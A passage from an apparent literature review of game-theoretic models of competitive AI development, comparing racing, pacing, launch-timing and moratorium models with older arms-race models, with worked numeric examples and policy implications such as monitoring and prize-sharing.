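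*To regulate or not* includes a version in which an unsafe developer's setback also harms a safe rival, and finds the same limits for short races. This offers limited reassurance, because a safe developer that loses a short race has already lost the prize and has only a little market income left for the setback to destroy. Two unsafe developers also still face a single chance p of losing everything. If either one's setback could independently ruin both, they would keep the prize with probability (1 − p)². With v at 1.5, universal safety would be better for developers when p is above 18 percent, down from 33.

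In very long races, unsafe work becomes more common when one developer's setback also harms its rivals. If a rival's setback makes a safe developer lose everything, conditionally safe developers have the advantage only when p is above 50 percent, up from 25 percent, because their own caution no longer protects them.

Experiments with real groups have studied shared losses, though not in a race. In a game that Milinski and colleagues designed with climate change in mind, six people each got €40 and could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of €120, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people contributed more when this risk was high. But even when the risk was 90 percent, only about half of the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads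 to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020), Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues repeated the 90 percent version with 246 people and made the ending uncertain for some groups. More than 65 percent of groups succeeded when they knew which round would be the last, and fewer did when the ending was very uncertain. With an uncertain ending, people contributed earlier, and members of successful groups tended to give more after the others had given more.

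People therefore copied each other in both games, which helped groups avoid a loss in the climate game but helped unsafe play spread in the AI race. The climate game had no prize for contributing the least, and the AI race had no loss that hit both players. An experiment would need both such a prize and a shared loss to test whether people would risk a shared disaster to win.

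## When rivals would choose to slow down

Economists can model a race with both a prize for the winner and a disaster shared by all, and ask whether self-interested rivals would slow down without being forced to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote two developers on the question. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Three recent models give different results on whether rivals could slow down without such an agreement.

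### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote after Amodei's public call in September 2026 to pace the frontier, models two profit-seeking firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast its technology advances, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the level of technology that safety researchers and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate that may grow with the distance from the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause above the threshold, their existing technology stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

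If a firm's technology is at level x and its rival's at level y, its profit is

exp(αx − βy)

where α is larger than β. Its own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it by less. Development itself costs nothing, so a firm has no reason to slow down except the danger and its rival's response. Pacing means advancing exactly with the threshold, at speed g.

Each firm's strategy depends only on the current state, which consists of the two technology levels and the position of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a firm whose rival plays this way loses nothing by doing the same, because how the firms reached their positions has no effect on future profits, future danger or what the rival will do next. A firm can still respond to a rival that speeds up, because the rival's resulting lead is part of the state.

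If one unit of time in Fudenberg and Koh's main example stands for ten years, the rates look fairly ordinary. A firm's own racing raises its profit by 20 percent a year (α = 0.2), and its rival's racing lowers it by 10 percent (β = 0.1). Firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and the threshold rises at half of full speed (g = 0.5). An income that grows at rate n and is subject to hazard h is then worth 1/(0.3 + h − n) times its current yearly amount.

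Suppose both firms are at the threshold. If they both pace, their profits grow by 5 percent a year without danger, which is worth 4.0 years of current profit. If they both race, profits grow by 10 percent a year, which is worth 1/(0.2 + h) years of current profit, where h is the annual hazard. Racing is therefore worth more only if the hazard is below 5 percent a year. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.

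But a firm cannot set its rival's pace. Suppose firm A is on the threshold and firm B is one year of full-speed work behind. If A slows to the threshold's pace while B races, B catches up after two years. The table gives the value to A of each of its choices, in years of A's current profit.

| Effective hazard | A keeps racing | A slows, and B slows once level | A slows, but B never does |
|---|---|---|---|
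| 3% a year | 4.35 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| 9% a year | 3.45 | 3.70 | 3.40 |
| 15% a year | 2.86 | 3.70 | 3.07 |

At 3 percent, A races whatever it expects B to do. Pacing cannot last between two evenly matched firms either, because each could guarantee itself a payoff of 4.35 by racing ahead, compared with 4.0 from pacing.

At 9 percent, A slows down if it expects B to do the same after catching up, and otherwise keeps racing. Racing and pacing are both equilibria, as arming and restraint were in Baliga and Sjöström's stag hunt. Both firms prefer pacing, but A's slowdown has no lasting benefit if B uses it to get ahead.

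At 15 percent, A gains by slowing down even if B never does, because A values two safe years more than its lead. Always racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

The general cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β), here 5 percent, and (1 − g)α, here 10 percent. The upper cutoff is the growth that A gives up by slowing alone. The other is lower because, when both slow down, each also benefits from the other's slower progress.

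Even when the hazard is high, firms keep racing if they start too far above the threshold, because the losses from waiting for it outweigh the benefits. With a constant hazard of 15 percent, two level firms pause if the threshold will reach them within about 2.3 years and race forever otherwise. A firm exactly level with a racing rival also cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival still sets the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh rule out always racing at high hazard because they require a strategy to make sense from every possible position, including those where one firm is ahead and can make both safer by slowing.

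### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent. Faster progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect never outweighs the first as long as the hazard does not rise at an increasing rate with distance from the threshold.

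A higher hazard favours pacing because it makes racing less valuable and leaves pacing as safe as before. Patience favours pacing only when the hazard grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold. In that case the later years of a race are the most dangerous, and a patient firm gives those years more weight.

Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can persist even as safety progress approaches full speed, provided the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold. At that speed of safety progress, a racing firm gains little over one that keeps to the threshold, but it also moves above the threshold very slowly, so the gain and the danger shrink together. In the example with g at 0.5, always racing is an equilibrium if each year's work above the threshold adds less than about 7.5 percentage points to the yearly hazard. As g approaches 1, this limit falls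 towards 4 points but never goes below that.

The result reverses if the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. Both cutoffs then fall to zero as g approaches 1, and a threshold that moves fast enough eliminates the racing equilibrium. The benefit of faster safety research therefore depends on whether danger begins gradually or suddenly, which is hard to know before anyone has crossed the threshold.

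If firms can remember the past, they can use a threat known as a grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either departs from the plan, and then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing exactly when both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, which is the same condition as before.

Memory also allows a more worrying kind of cooperation, in which rivals who trust each other run risks together. If α is larger than the sum of the discount rate and the hazard, and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The firms in the model care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society.

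### Hidden progress

Firms usually know more about their own unreleased systems than their rivals do. In another version of the model, new technology becomes public, earns profits and creates danger only after a lag of L years. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces can build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival notices. The rival responds by racing, but it cannot catch up.

The table uses the same rates as before, with a constant hazard above the threshold.

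| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. Below 5 percent, pacing fails even if everything is public. From 10 percent upwards, a firm that expects its rival to pace has no incentive to race ahead, even in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that between these levels, firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting an embedded evaluator such as METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Openness makes pacing possible but does not ensure it, because both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

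This version also leaves out the risk that technology could cause a disaster before its release, which is one reason for wanting to look inside a laboratory. Secrecy in the model therefore affects only who gets ahead.

### Launching before a rival does

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, studies a race that one launch decides, and reaches a much darker conclusion. Two states are preparing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work that people can. Standard investment theory advises waiting when a project is irreversible and its outcome very uncertain. Waiting has a further benefit in Tan's model, because the chance that the technology works safely rises with the time t spent on safety research:

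s = 1 − exp(−kt)

Here k is the rate at which researchers learn. Launching costs I. If the launch is safe, the state that launched gets a prize worth V and the other gets nothing. If it goes wrong, both lose D. The average payoffs are:

launching first: sV − (1 − s)D − I

being second: −(1 − s)D

The loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Launching first is better whenever V is above I/s, however bad the disaster would be. But launching has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − s)D)/s. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. A state in this region launches even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival launches instead.

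Tan places the United States and China inside the region on a schematic diagram, but does not estimate any of the quantities. To illustrate the trap with invented numbers, suppose the prize is 100, the cost of launching is 10, the loss from a disaster is 200, and k is 0.1 a year.

| Year of the launch | Chance that it is safe | Launching first | Being second | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
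| 1.1 | 10% | −180 | −180 | −180 |
| 5 | 39% | −92 | −121 | −107 |
| 12 | 70% | 0 | −60 | −30 |
| 20 | 86% | 49 | −27 | 11 |
| 30 | 95% | 75 | −10 | 33 |

Both states would do better if neither launched before year 30, even if a coin toss then decided who went first. But a state that expects its rival to launch in year 30 would rather launch just before, which hardly changes the risk of disaster and turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 75. The rival can foresee this and plan to launch earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to about year 1.1, when launching first is no better than launching second and nine launches in ten would end in disaster.

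The suicide region in this example runs from year 1.1 to year 12. Doubling the loss from a disaster to 400 extends the region to year 17 without delaying its start. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a more destructive war is a stronger reason to hold back because a state avoids the war by not striking first. A state that decides against launching AGI, however, still suffers the disaster if its rival's launch goes wrong.

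For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, would slow the race. This is convincing if states conclude only that a disaster would be worse than they thought. But they might also conclude that a disaster is more likely, which does matter in Tan's formula. If both states lower their estimate of s from 0.5 to 0.25, the prize that triggers a launch doubles from 20 to 40.

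Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A disaster would cause each of the two states a loss of D, so one remedy is to make the state that launches liable for twice D. States would post the money in advance and forfeit it if they launched without a safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the loss from global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still narrow the region.

The other remedy is to share the prize, as under the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied. If the second state gets a share f, the trigger rises to I/(s(1 − 2f)). With s = 0.5, as in the example, f must reach about 48 percent before the states wait until a launch would benefit them jointly. That is close to an equal split, at which neither state would have any reason to launch first.

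Tan sets out to explain why states ignore the usual advice to wait, but the model does not measure the value of waiting under uncertainty. The prize's value fluctuates randomly, but neither threshold depends on this fluctuation. The result comes from the all-or-nothing prize and from a launch to which nobody can respond.

### A moratorium or a race

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work, can be in a state's own interest. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to pause, with a safety level of 1, or race, with a safety level of 0.85. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead through the logistic formula, with decisiveness m. The lead is the gap in capability, plus 0.15 for a state that races while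 its rival pauses.

Roussel and colleagues replace m with 1/σ and describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one of the two states always wins in their formula, so σ measures the role of luck in the outcome.

Each state values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's at 1 − W, and each loses C in a disaster. The winner's advantage, W, plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model, but a disaster can now be far worse than losing because C has no upper limit.

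Take two equally capable states, with m at 10 and C at 1. If both pause, each wins half the time, and its average payoff is 1 − 0.5W. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent. A win is then worth only 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, because 15 percent of wins end in disaster. Adding the 18 percent of cases in which the careful rival wins gives the racing state

0.82 × 0.70 + 0.18 × (1 − W)

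or about 0.755 − 0.182W. The two payoffs are equal when W is about 0.77. Below that, neither state gains by racing as long as the other pauses.

If the other side races, a state does best to pause only if W is below 0.20. Between 0.20 and 0.77, each state does best to match the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria. Above 0.77, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. For other values of C and m, the table gives the highest W at which a state would pause, still assuming equal capabilities.

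| Cost of disaster (C) | Rival pauses, m = 10 | Rival races, m = 10 | Rival pauses, m = 5 | Rival races, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.20 | Any W | 0.63 |
| 2 | Any W | 0.30 | Any W | 0.95 |
| 4 | Any W | 0.51 | Any W | Any W |

As in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, luck encourages caution.

A capability gap can prevent a mutual pause or ensure one, depending on C. Suppose W is 1, m is 10 and the frontrunner leads by 0.2. If C is 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. Two equally capable states with the same C could have agreed to pause. If C is 4, the laggard also prefers to pause, so a mutual pause is the only equilibrium, while two equally capable states might still race.

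The figure of 0.85 comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The model assumes that a pause would remove all of the danger, but such answers do not show how much it would remove.

The word "moratorium" is also misleading, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, only more carefully. Under a real ban nobody would build it, and a state that broke the ban would be sure of winning, which would be worth 0.70 to it with C at 1. A ban would therefore hold only if each state valued a world without superintelligence at more than 0.70. Nothing in the model supports that assumption, so the case for careful development is stronger than the case for a ban.

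Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited now. They argue that it is growing because governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This evidence shows concern, but not how governments would weigh a disaster against losing to a rival. With W at 1 and m at 10, even a mutual pause between two evenly matched states can hold only if C is above about 1.6.

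### Why the models disagree

These models differ most on whether one side can reduce the danger by holding back. In Tan's model it cannot, because the rival launches at almost the same moment with equally unsafe technology, so the size of the disaster does not affect whether rivals slow down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses makes its own victory safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm that slows down protects both firms until its rival catches up. A worse or more likely disaster therefore gives rivals more reason to be careful in these two models.

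The prizes also differ. In Tan's model, the loser never gets anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm one year ahead earns only about a tenth more than it would if its rival caught up, and the firm behind keeps making money. A firm that gives up such a lead loses little. Which case AI resembles more depends on whether an early lead would become permanent, and modelers have to assume an answer.

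All three models assume the rivals agree about the danger. If they don't, one optimist can be enough to start a race. Suppose firm A believes the hazard is 9 percent a year and firm B believes it is 3 percent. B prefers racing to pacing, so it will not slow down after catching up. A knows this and races too, since racing gives it 3.45 and not racing gives it 3.40.

In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own technology is safer than its rival's has a reason to launch first. If it gives its own technology a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 45 percent, it gains 0.05 × D by going first. When D is 200, the gain is 10, which covers the cost of launching, so the state would launch even if there were no prize. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the disaster, so the state that fears a disaster most may be the most eager to launch first. Both states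 may reason this way, although they cannot both be the safer one.

The models also differ on whether a rival can see a move in time to answer it. In Tan's model, the first launch ends the race, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses without seeing the other's choice. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms decide when to stop for good, and the danger comes only from further development. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier never passes the point at which a firm left to develop alone would rather stop. Either firm can end the race at that point by stopping first, because the other will then stop too.

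If news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger. When the news is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. If each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a type that never stops, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With more trust, stopping at once is also an equilibrium, but faster news can then make firms less willing to stop first, because each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

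Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both states are far from being able to launch. Near the end of the race, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because the state that is behind may rush to launch an unsafe system first if it sees that its rival is about to launch.

Even monitoring that works at the start of a pause may not be enough later. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's illustrative example, a follower needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins and less than 6 months two years later. As catching up gets faster, the countries must pay for closer monitoring to deter cheating, and after month 18.9 this monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. If both also carry out verified safety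 research, cooperation can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start.

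## Which assumptions carried over from the military models

Any model of rivalry must make assumptions about what the players know, how alike they are and what they want. AI modellers have often made the same assumptions as military modellers, borrowing some and, it seems, arriving at others independently. But they sometimes differ. In Richardson's equations each side reacts to the other's true level of arms, whereas a country can cheat in secret during the pause that Gan models.

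### Borrowing and resemblance

Armstrong and colleagues described their subject as an AI arms race, but their report cites no model of an arms race or a patent race. Six of its seven references are about artificial intelligence, and the other is Bostrom's paper on information hazards. The person who announced the report online asked readers for the most similar work they knew. One reader thought of a well-known model of bank runs, in which depositors may all stay calm or all rush to withdraw their money, but doubted that a realistic model of AI development would have two such outcomes. In 2026, Fudenberg and Koh published a model of AI development that has two such outcomes.

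The borrowing is easier to document in later work. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Richardson, Huntington, Jervis, Kydd and Fearon. Their formula for the odds of winning comes from a family of formulas that economists use to model wars. The parameter m represents the advantage of attacking in the war models and the predictability of research in theirs. Stafford and colleagues cite Fearon and, as is common in arms-race models, let a state's strategy depend only on the current position, not on how the race got there. Their assumption that discoveries arrive by chance comes from patent-race models. Fudenberg and Koh also build on patent-race models, and Fudenberg co-wrote one of the early patent-race models.

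Koubi's model of a race to invent a weapon is the closest military predecessor, but it is missing from this trail of citations. Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that research on such races has lacked a standard model, and they do not cite her. The states in her model know how far their rivals have got, as the teams do in one version of the 2013 model. This resemblance is not evidence of borrowing, because full knowledge is the easiest case to solve. A missing citation does not rule out influence either, since anyone trained in game theory knows the Prisoner's Dilemma.

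The table describes the main version of each model.

| Model | Knowledge of the rival | Are the players alike? | What they choose | Is there a finish? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson | Its arms | They may differ | Nothing; they follow rules | No | Arming without limit |
| *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* | Its arms, but not its motives | Motives differ | Whether to build and attack | No | War |
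| Baliga and Sjöström | Not its cost of arming | Costs differ | Whether to arm, once | No | An arms race nobody wants |
| Fearon | Its arms and motives | Yes | Whether to build and attack, every period | Only through war | Conquest or wasted money |
| Koubi | Its progress | Progress differs | Research spending | Yes, but finishing second has value | A better-armed rival |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its capability, or nothing | Capabilities differ | Safety, once | Yes | The winner's accident |
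| *To regulate or not* | Its last move | Strategies differ | Nothing; they copy success | Yes | A careless developer's own setback |
| Stafford and colleagues | Its level of knowledge | Knowledge differs | Whether to deploy, every period | Yes | Either side's accident |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Its capability, or nothing | Capabilities differ | Safety, once | Yes, partly by luck | The winner's accident |
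| Tan | Everything | Yes | When to launch | Yes | The first launch |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Its progress, at once or after a lag | Progress differs | Speed, at every moment | No | Technology ahead of safety |

Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, so in that respect it is closer to Fearon's arms build-up than to the 2013 model.

### Knowing the rival's strength

In Richardson's model, governments never misjudge a rival's arms. Military modellers later studied hidden strength, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite several examples. In one, by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, states keep their capabilities secret to get better terms in negotiations, although this makes war more likely. *A mathematical model of arm races* (2025) describes how rivals' true strengths and their estimates of each other's strength change together.

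The 2013 model shows why the difference between true and estimated strength matters. Suppose the true gap between two teams is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If both know the gap, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the laggard chooses 0.3, which leaves the laggard just behind. The table shows what happens if both misjudge the gap by 0.1.

| Gap both teams believe in | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
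|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Leader | 60% |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.6 | 0.3 | Leader | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Laggard | 60% |

If the teams think the race is closer than it is, the leader takes too few precautions. If they think it is less close than it is, the leader takes so many that the laggard unexpectedly wins with a less safe system. The results would change less abruptly if luck played some part in the race.

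#### Why the verdict on openness changed

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, models of ordinary arms races tend to find that better information about a rival's strength reduces risk. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues found that it increases risk, because the teams in their model move only once and so can't respond when a rival uses what it learns to cut corners on safety. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the race, which makes evenly matched rivals react less sharply to each other. They concluded that openness is often safer, but that conclusion depends on a questionable step in their mathematics.

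In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, openness helps because a firm can respond in time when its rival speeds up. This is compatible with a different result for openness about rivals' strength, because knowing how rivals rank in strength is different from knowing whether a rival has kept to an agreed pace.

#### What AI developers can see

Developers can test each other's released models, but the results are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that scores models on a single scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 154, with an error range of 151.5 to 158.4. If a rival model has an equally wide range and the errors are independent, the gap between the two is uncertain by nearly 5 points in either direction. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a trend of about 15.5 points a year for Anthropic's models before a recent acceleration,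 so 5 points is nearly four months of progress. The conversion is rough because Anthropic calculated its scores partly from internal tests.

Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too little computing power. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that a fixed computing budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which would show how far the model's abilities extend.

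Public results also arrive late. Anthropic's best score rose by about 8 points between February and April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, so a competitor that extrapolated the old trend would have expected the score about four months later than it came.

Outside evaluators can see more than competitors can. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies use them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers read a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages missing from the public version. Such access could support the kind of openness Fudenberg and Koh recommend, but only if evaluators are allowed to tell competitors what they need to know about a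 company's pace.

Computing power is hard to observe too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates how much each developer uses, which is different from how much it owns. For example, Anthropic rents some computing power from Google, so Google DeepMind can't use those chips.

Observation is even harder between countries. Vaynman and Volpe argue that a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects how much states can learn about each other under an arms control agreement. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors could not tell its military uses from its civilian ones without seeing military and commercial secrets.

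*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on how much this uncertainty matters. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states must guess at each other's capabilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads competitors to cut corners. A government could therefore reduce one danger while increasing the other. Kreps's concern resembles the mistrust in Kydd's and Baliga and Sjöström's models, while Brundage's resembles the safety-speed trade-off in the 2013 model.

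For now, AI developers are somewhere between the private and public cases of the 2013 model. Each knows roughly how advanced its rivals were at their last release, so the time-lag version of Fudenberg and Koh's model describes them better than either case does.

### When rivals are not alike

Richardson's condition for a runaway race holds no matter how much the two sides differ, but his test of whether their budgets fit a straight line assumed that the sides were alike. The spiral of fear in Baliga and Sjöström's example requires them to be alike in a different way. Both governments' costs of arming must be private, because the spiral can stop if everyone knows just one of them.

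In the 2013 model, evenly matched rivals abandon all precautions, but this result no longer holds when they are unequal or when luck plays a part. Competition still reduces safety in those cases. Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 do not know their capabilities. Each chooses a safety level of 0.50, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If one team has a head start of 0.3 that both know about, the same reasoning leads it to choose about 0.66 and the other 0.45, and the risk falls to 43 percent. The head start lets the favoured team be more cautious, but it still takes a considerable risk.

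Differences in payoffs can prevent an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms that remember the past can keep pacing if each prefers joint pacing to joint racing, even when their profits follow different formulas. With the rates from their main example and a hazard of 6 percent a year, pacing is worth 4.0 years of current profit and racing 3.8. If one firm's own progress raises its profit by 25 percent a year instead of 20, pacing is worth 4.4 to that firm and racing 4.8, so it races and the agreement fails, even though its rival still prefers pacing.

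A race is harder to describe as simply close or uneven when it has three players. Stafford and colleagues found that a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a race with one leader and two laggards, at intermediate levels of enmity and of the weaker technology's effectiveness. They considered only equilibria in which states in the same position behave the same way, so they did not explore the effects of national temperament.

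The United States and China have unequal access to advanced chips, and both governments are trying to change this. Stafford and colleagues describe how in 2022 the United States subsidised domestic chip factories and restricted chip exports to China, while China invested heavily in its own production. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues fix capability before the race begins, so they cannot show whether such policies make the race safer. The gap between the two countries' best models is also hard to measure. With errors as large as those in the Epoch example, a country measured as three months ahead might not be ahead.

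### Single actors, single scales and relative position

Most of these models treat a state or company as one decision-maker. But President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that someone "down the chain of command" might start a war by mistake. The country's safety level therefore depended on many people's judgement. People within AI companies also hold different views. Fudenberg and Koh report that in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development.

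Modellers also measure strength on a single scale, such as pounds sterling for Richardson or capability for Armstrong and colleagues. For AI, a natural measure is the total computing power used to train a model, but Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains why this can be misleading. OpenAI's o1 owed much of its ability to training in step-by-step reasoning, which probably used less than 10 percent of the computing power used in GPT-4o's initial training. Two developers with the same total could therefore have models of very different ability. The United States and China may also not be competing for the same thing. The editors of the volume by Kreps and colleagues cite Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, who count five separate AI races between the two countries.

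Almost every model includes the value of being ahead. The 2013 model represents it as enmity, and Fudenberg and Koh's represents it as the profit lost to a rival's progress. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity may be high because the players are already hostile, or because the technology is so powerful that losing even to a friendly rival would be dangerous. They suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if Britain had been the other country building one.

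Losing the race to AGI may be less dangerous than the governments in it assume. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely invade a well-prepared nuclear rival, because the invader could not count on destroying every enemy weapon in a first strike or build a perfect defence. *Against racing to AGI* also questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If this is right, leaders have less reason to cut back on safety. But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, warns that a mistaken belief that a rival has a new weapon could provoke an attack.

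### What the AI models add

Compared with Richardson's equations, the AI models add a prize for finishing first, a disaster that harms everyone, and a choice about how much safety to give up for speed. The prize was already central to models of patent races and to Koubi's model, but the shared disaster is a larger change. Fudenberg and Koh point out that research in the patent-race models they build on does not create a common danger, and Stafford and colleagues note that the main loss in much of that literature is wasted research spending.

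Nuclear powers faced a trade-off between military readiness and the risk of accidental war before anyone modelled AI races. They had to decide whether to keep their forces on high alert and whether to fit locks that prevent a launch without a secret code. Military modellers could have included this trade-off, but the models from Richardson to Fearon leave it out.

The risk of a shared disaster also gives players a reason for restraint that the states in Fearon's model lack, because in most of the AI models a careful winner is less likely to be harmed by its own technology.

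### Is "arms race" the right name?

Critics such as the defence analyst Paul Scharre reject the comparison with an arms race. AI has many civilian uses, and much of the competition is between companies that want customers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* lists other features of real competition that its simple race leaves out, including regulation, reputation and repeated public signals. A company with a reputation to protect may have commercial reasons for caution, which these models omit.

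Another objection is that talking about a race can help create one, a risk Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing reduces the chance of cooperation on safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

In the stag hunt, one of the older models, a speech about an inevitable race could make a government think its rival is more likely to arm. If that likelihood seems high enough, the government arms itself, even if the rival's plans have not changed.

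The modellers' best reply is that their results do not depend on weapons or on the word "race". Armstrong and colleagues say their model applies to any competition that gives a large advantage to whoever finishes first. Teams in their model take full precautions if enmity is zero, whatever the competition is called. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profits and have no hostility toward each other, but they still race when the danger is low.

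This answers the complaint about the name better than the complaint about its effects. Policymakers may remember the phrase "AI arms race" and forget the conditions under which the models predict restraint. But if talk of a race can move rivals from restraint to racing, believable talk of restraint can move them back, provided both outcomes are equilibria. When the hazard is below Fudenberg and Koh's lower limit, the firms in their model cannot sustain pacing, so changing the vocabulary would not help.

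## What the models predict about safety investment, and what developers do

"Safety investment" has two meanings in these models. In *Racing to the Precipice* it is a precaution that slows a developer down and makes only its own technology less dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it is progress made outside the two firms that raises the level of technology safe for both. An example of the first is holding back a model for a month of extra tests. An example of the second is a published method for catching a model that deceives its users, which every developer can use.

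An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Two developers each have a safety level of 0.8, an enmity of 0.7 and an even chance of winning. One can move some staff to safety work, which lowers its chance of winning from 50 to 48 percent. The staff can either work on precautions, which raises only their own developer's safety level to 0.82, or publish research, which raises both developers' levels to 0.82.

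| What the developer does | Its average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.520 |
| Takes the precaution | 0.518 |
| Publishes the research | 0.522 |

The research is worth the lost speed because it also protects the developer when its rival wins, but the precaution is not. The developer would do even better, at 0.544, if the rival did the research, so each would prefer that the other do it. If enmity were 1, a rival's safe win would be worth nothing to the developer, and it would neither do the research nor take the precaution.

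### The number of developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams usually make a race more dangerous.

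Firms race to build AGI when there are more than a critical number of them, even though building it has a negative expected value. States in Tan's model do the same, because a state that stays out still suffers if its rival's launch goes wrong.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it makes disaster less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number and more likely when it is above. In an industry with only a few firms, a limit on computing power could therefore make disaster more likely. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Wioletta Dziuda recommending policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

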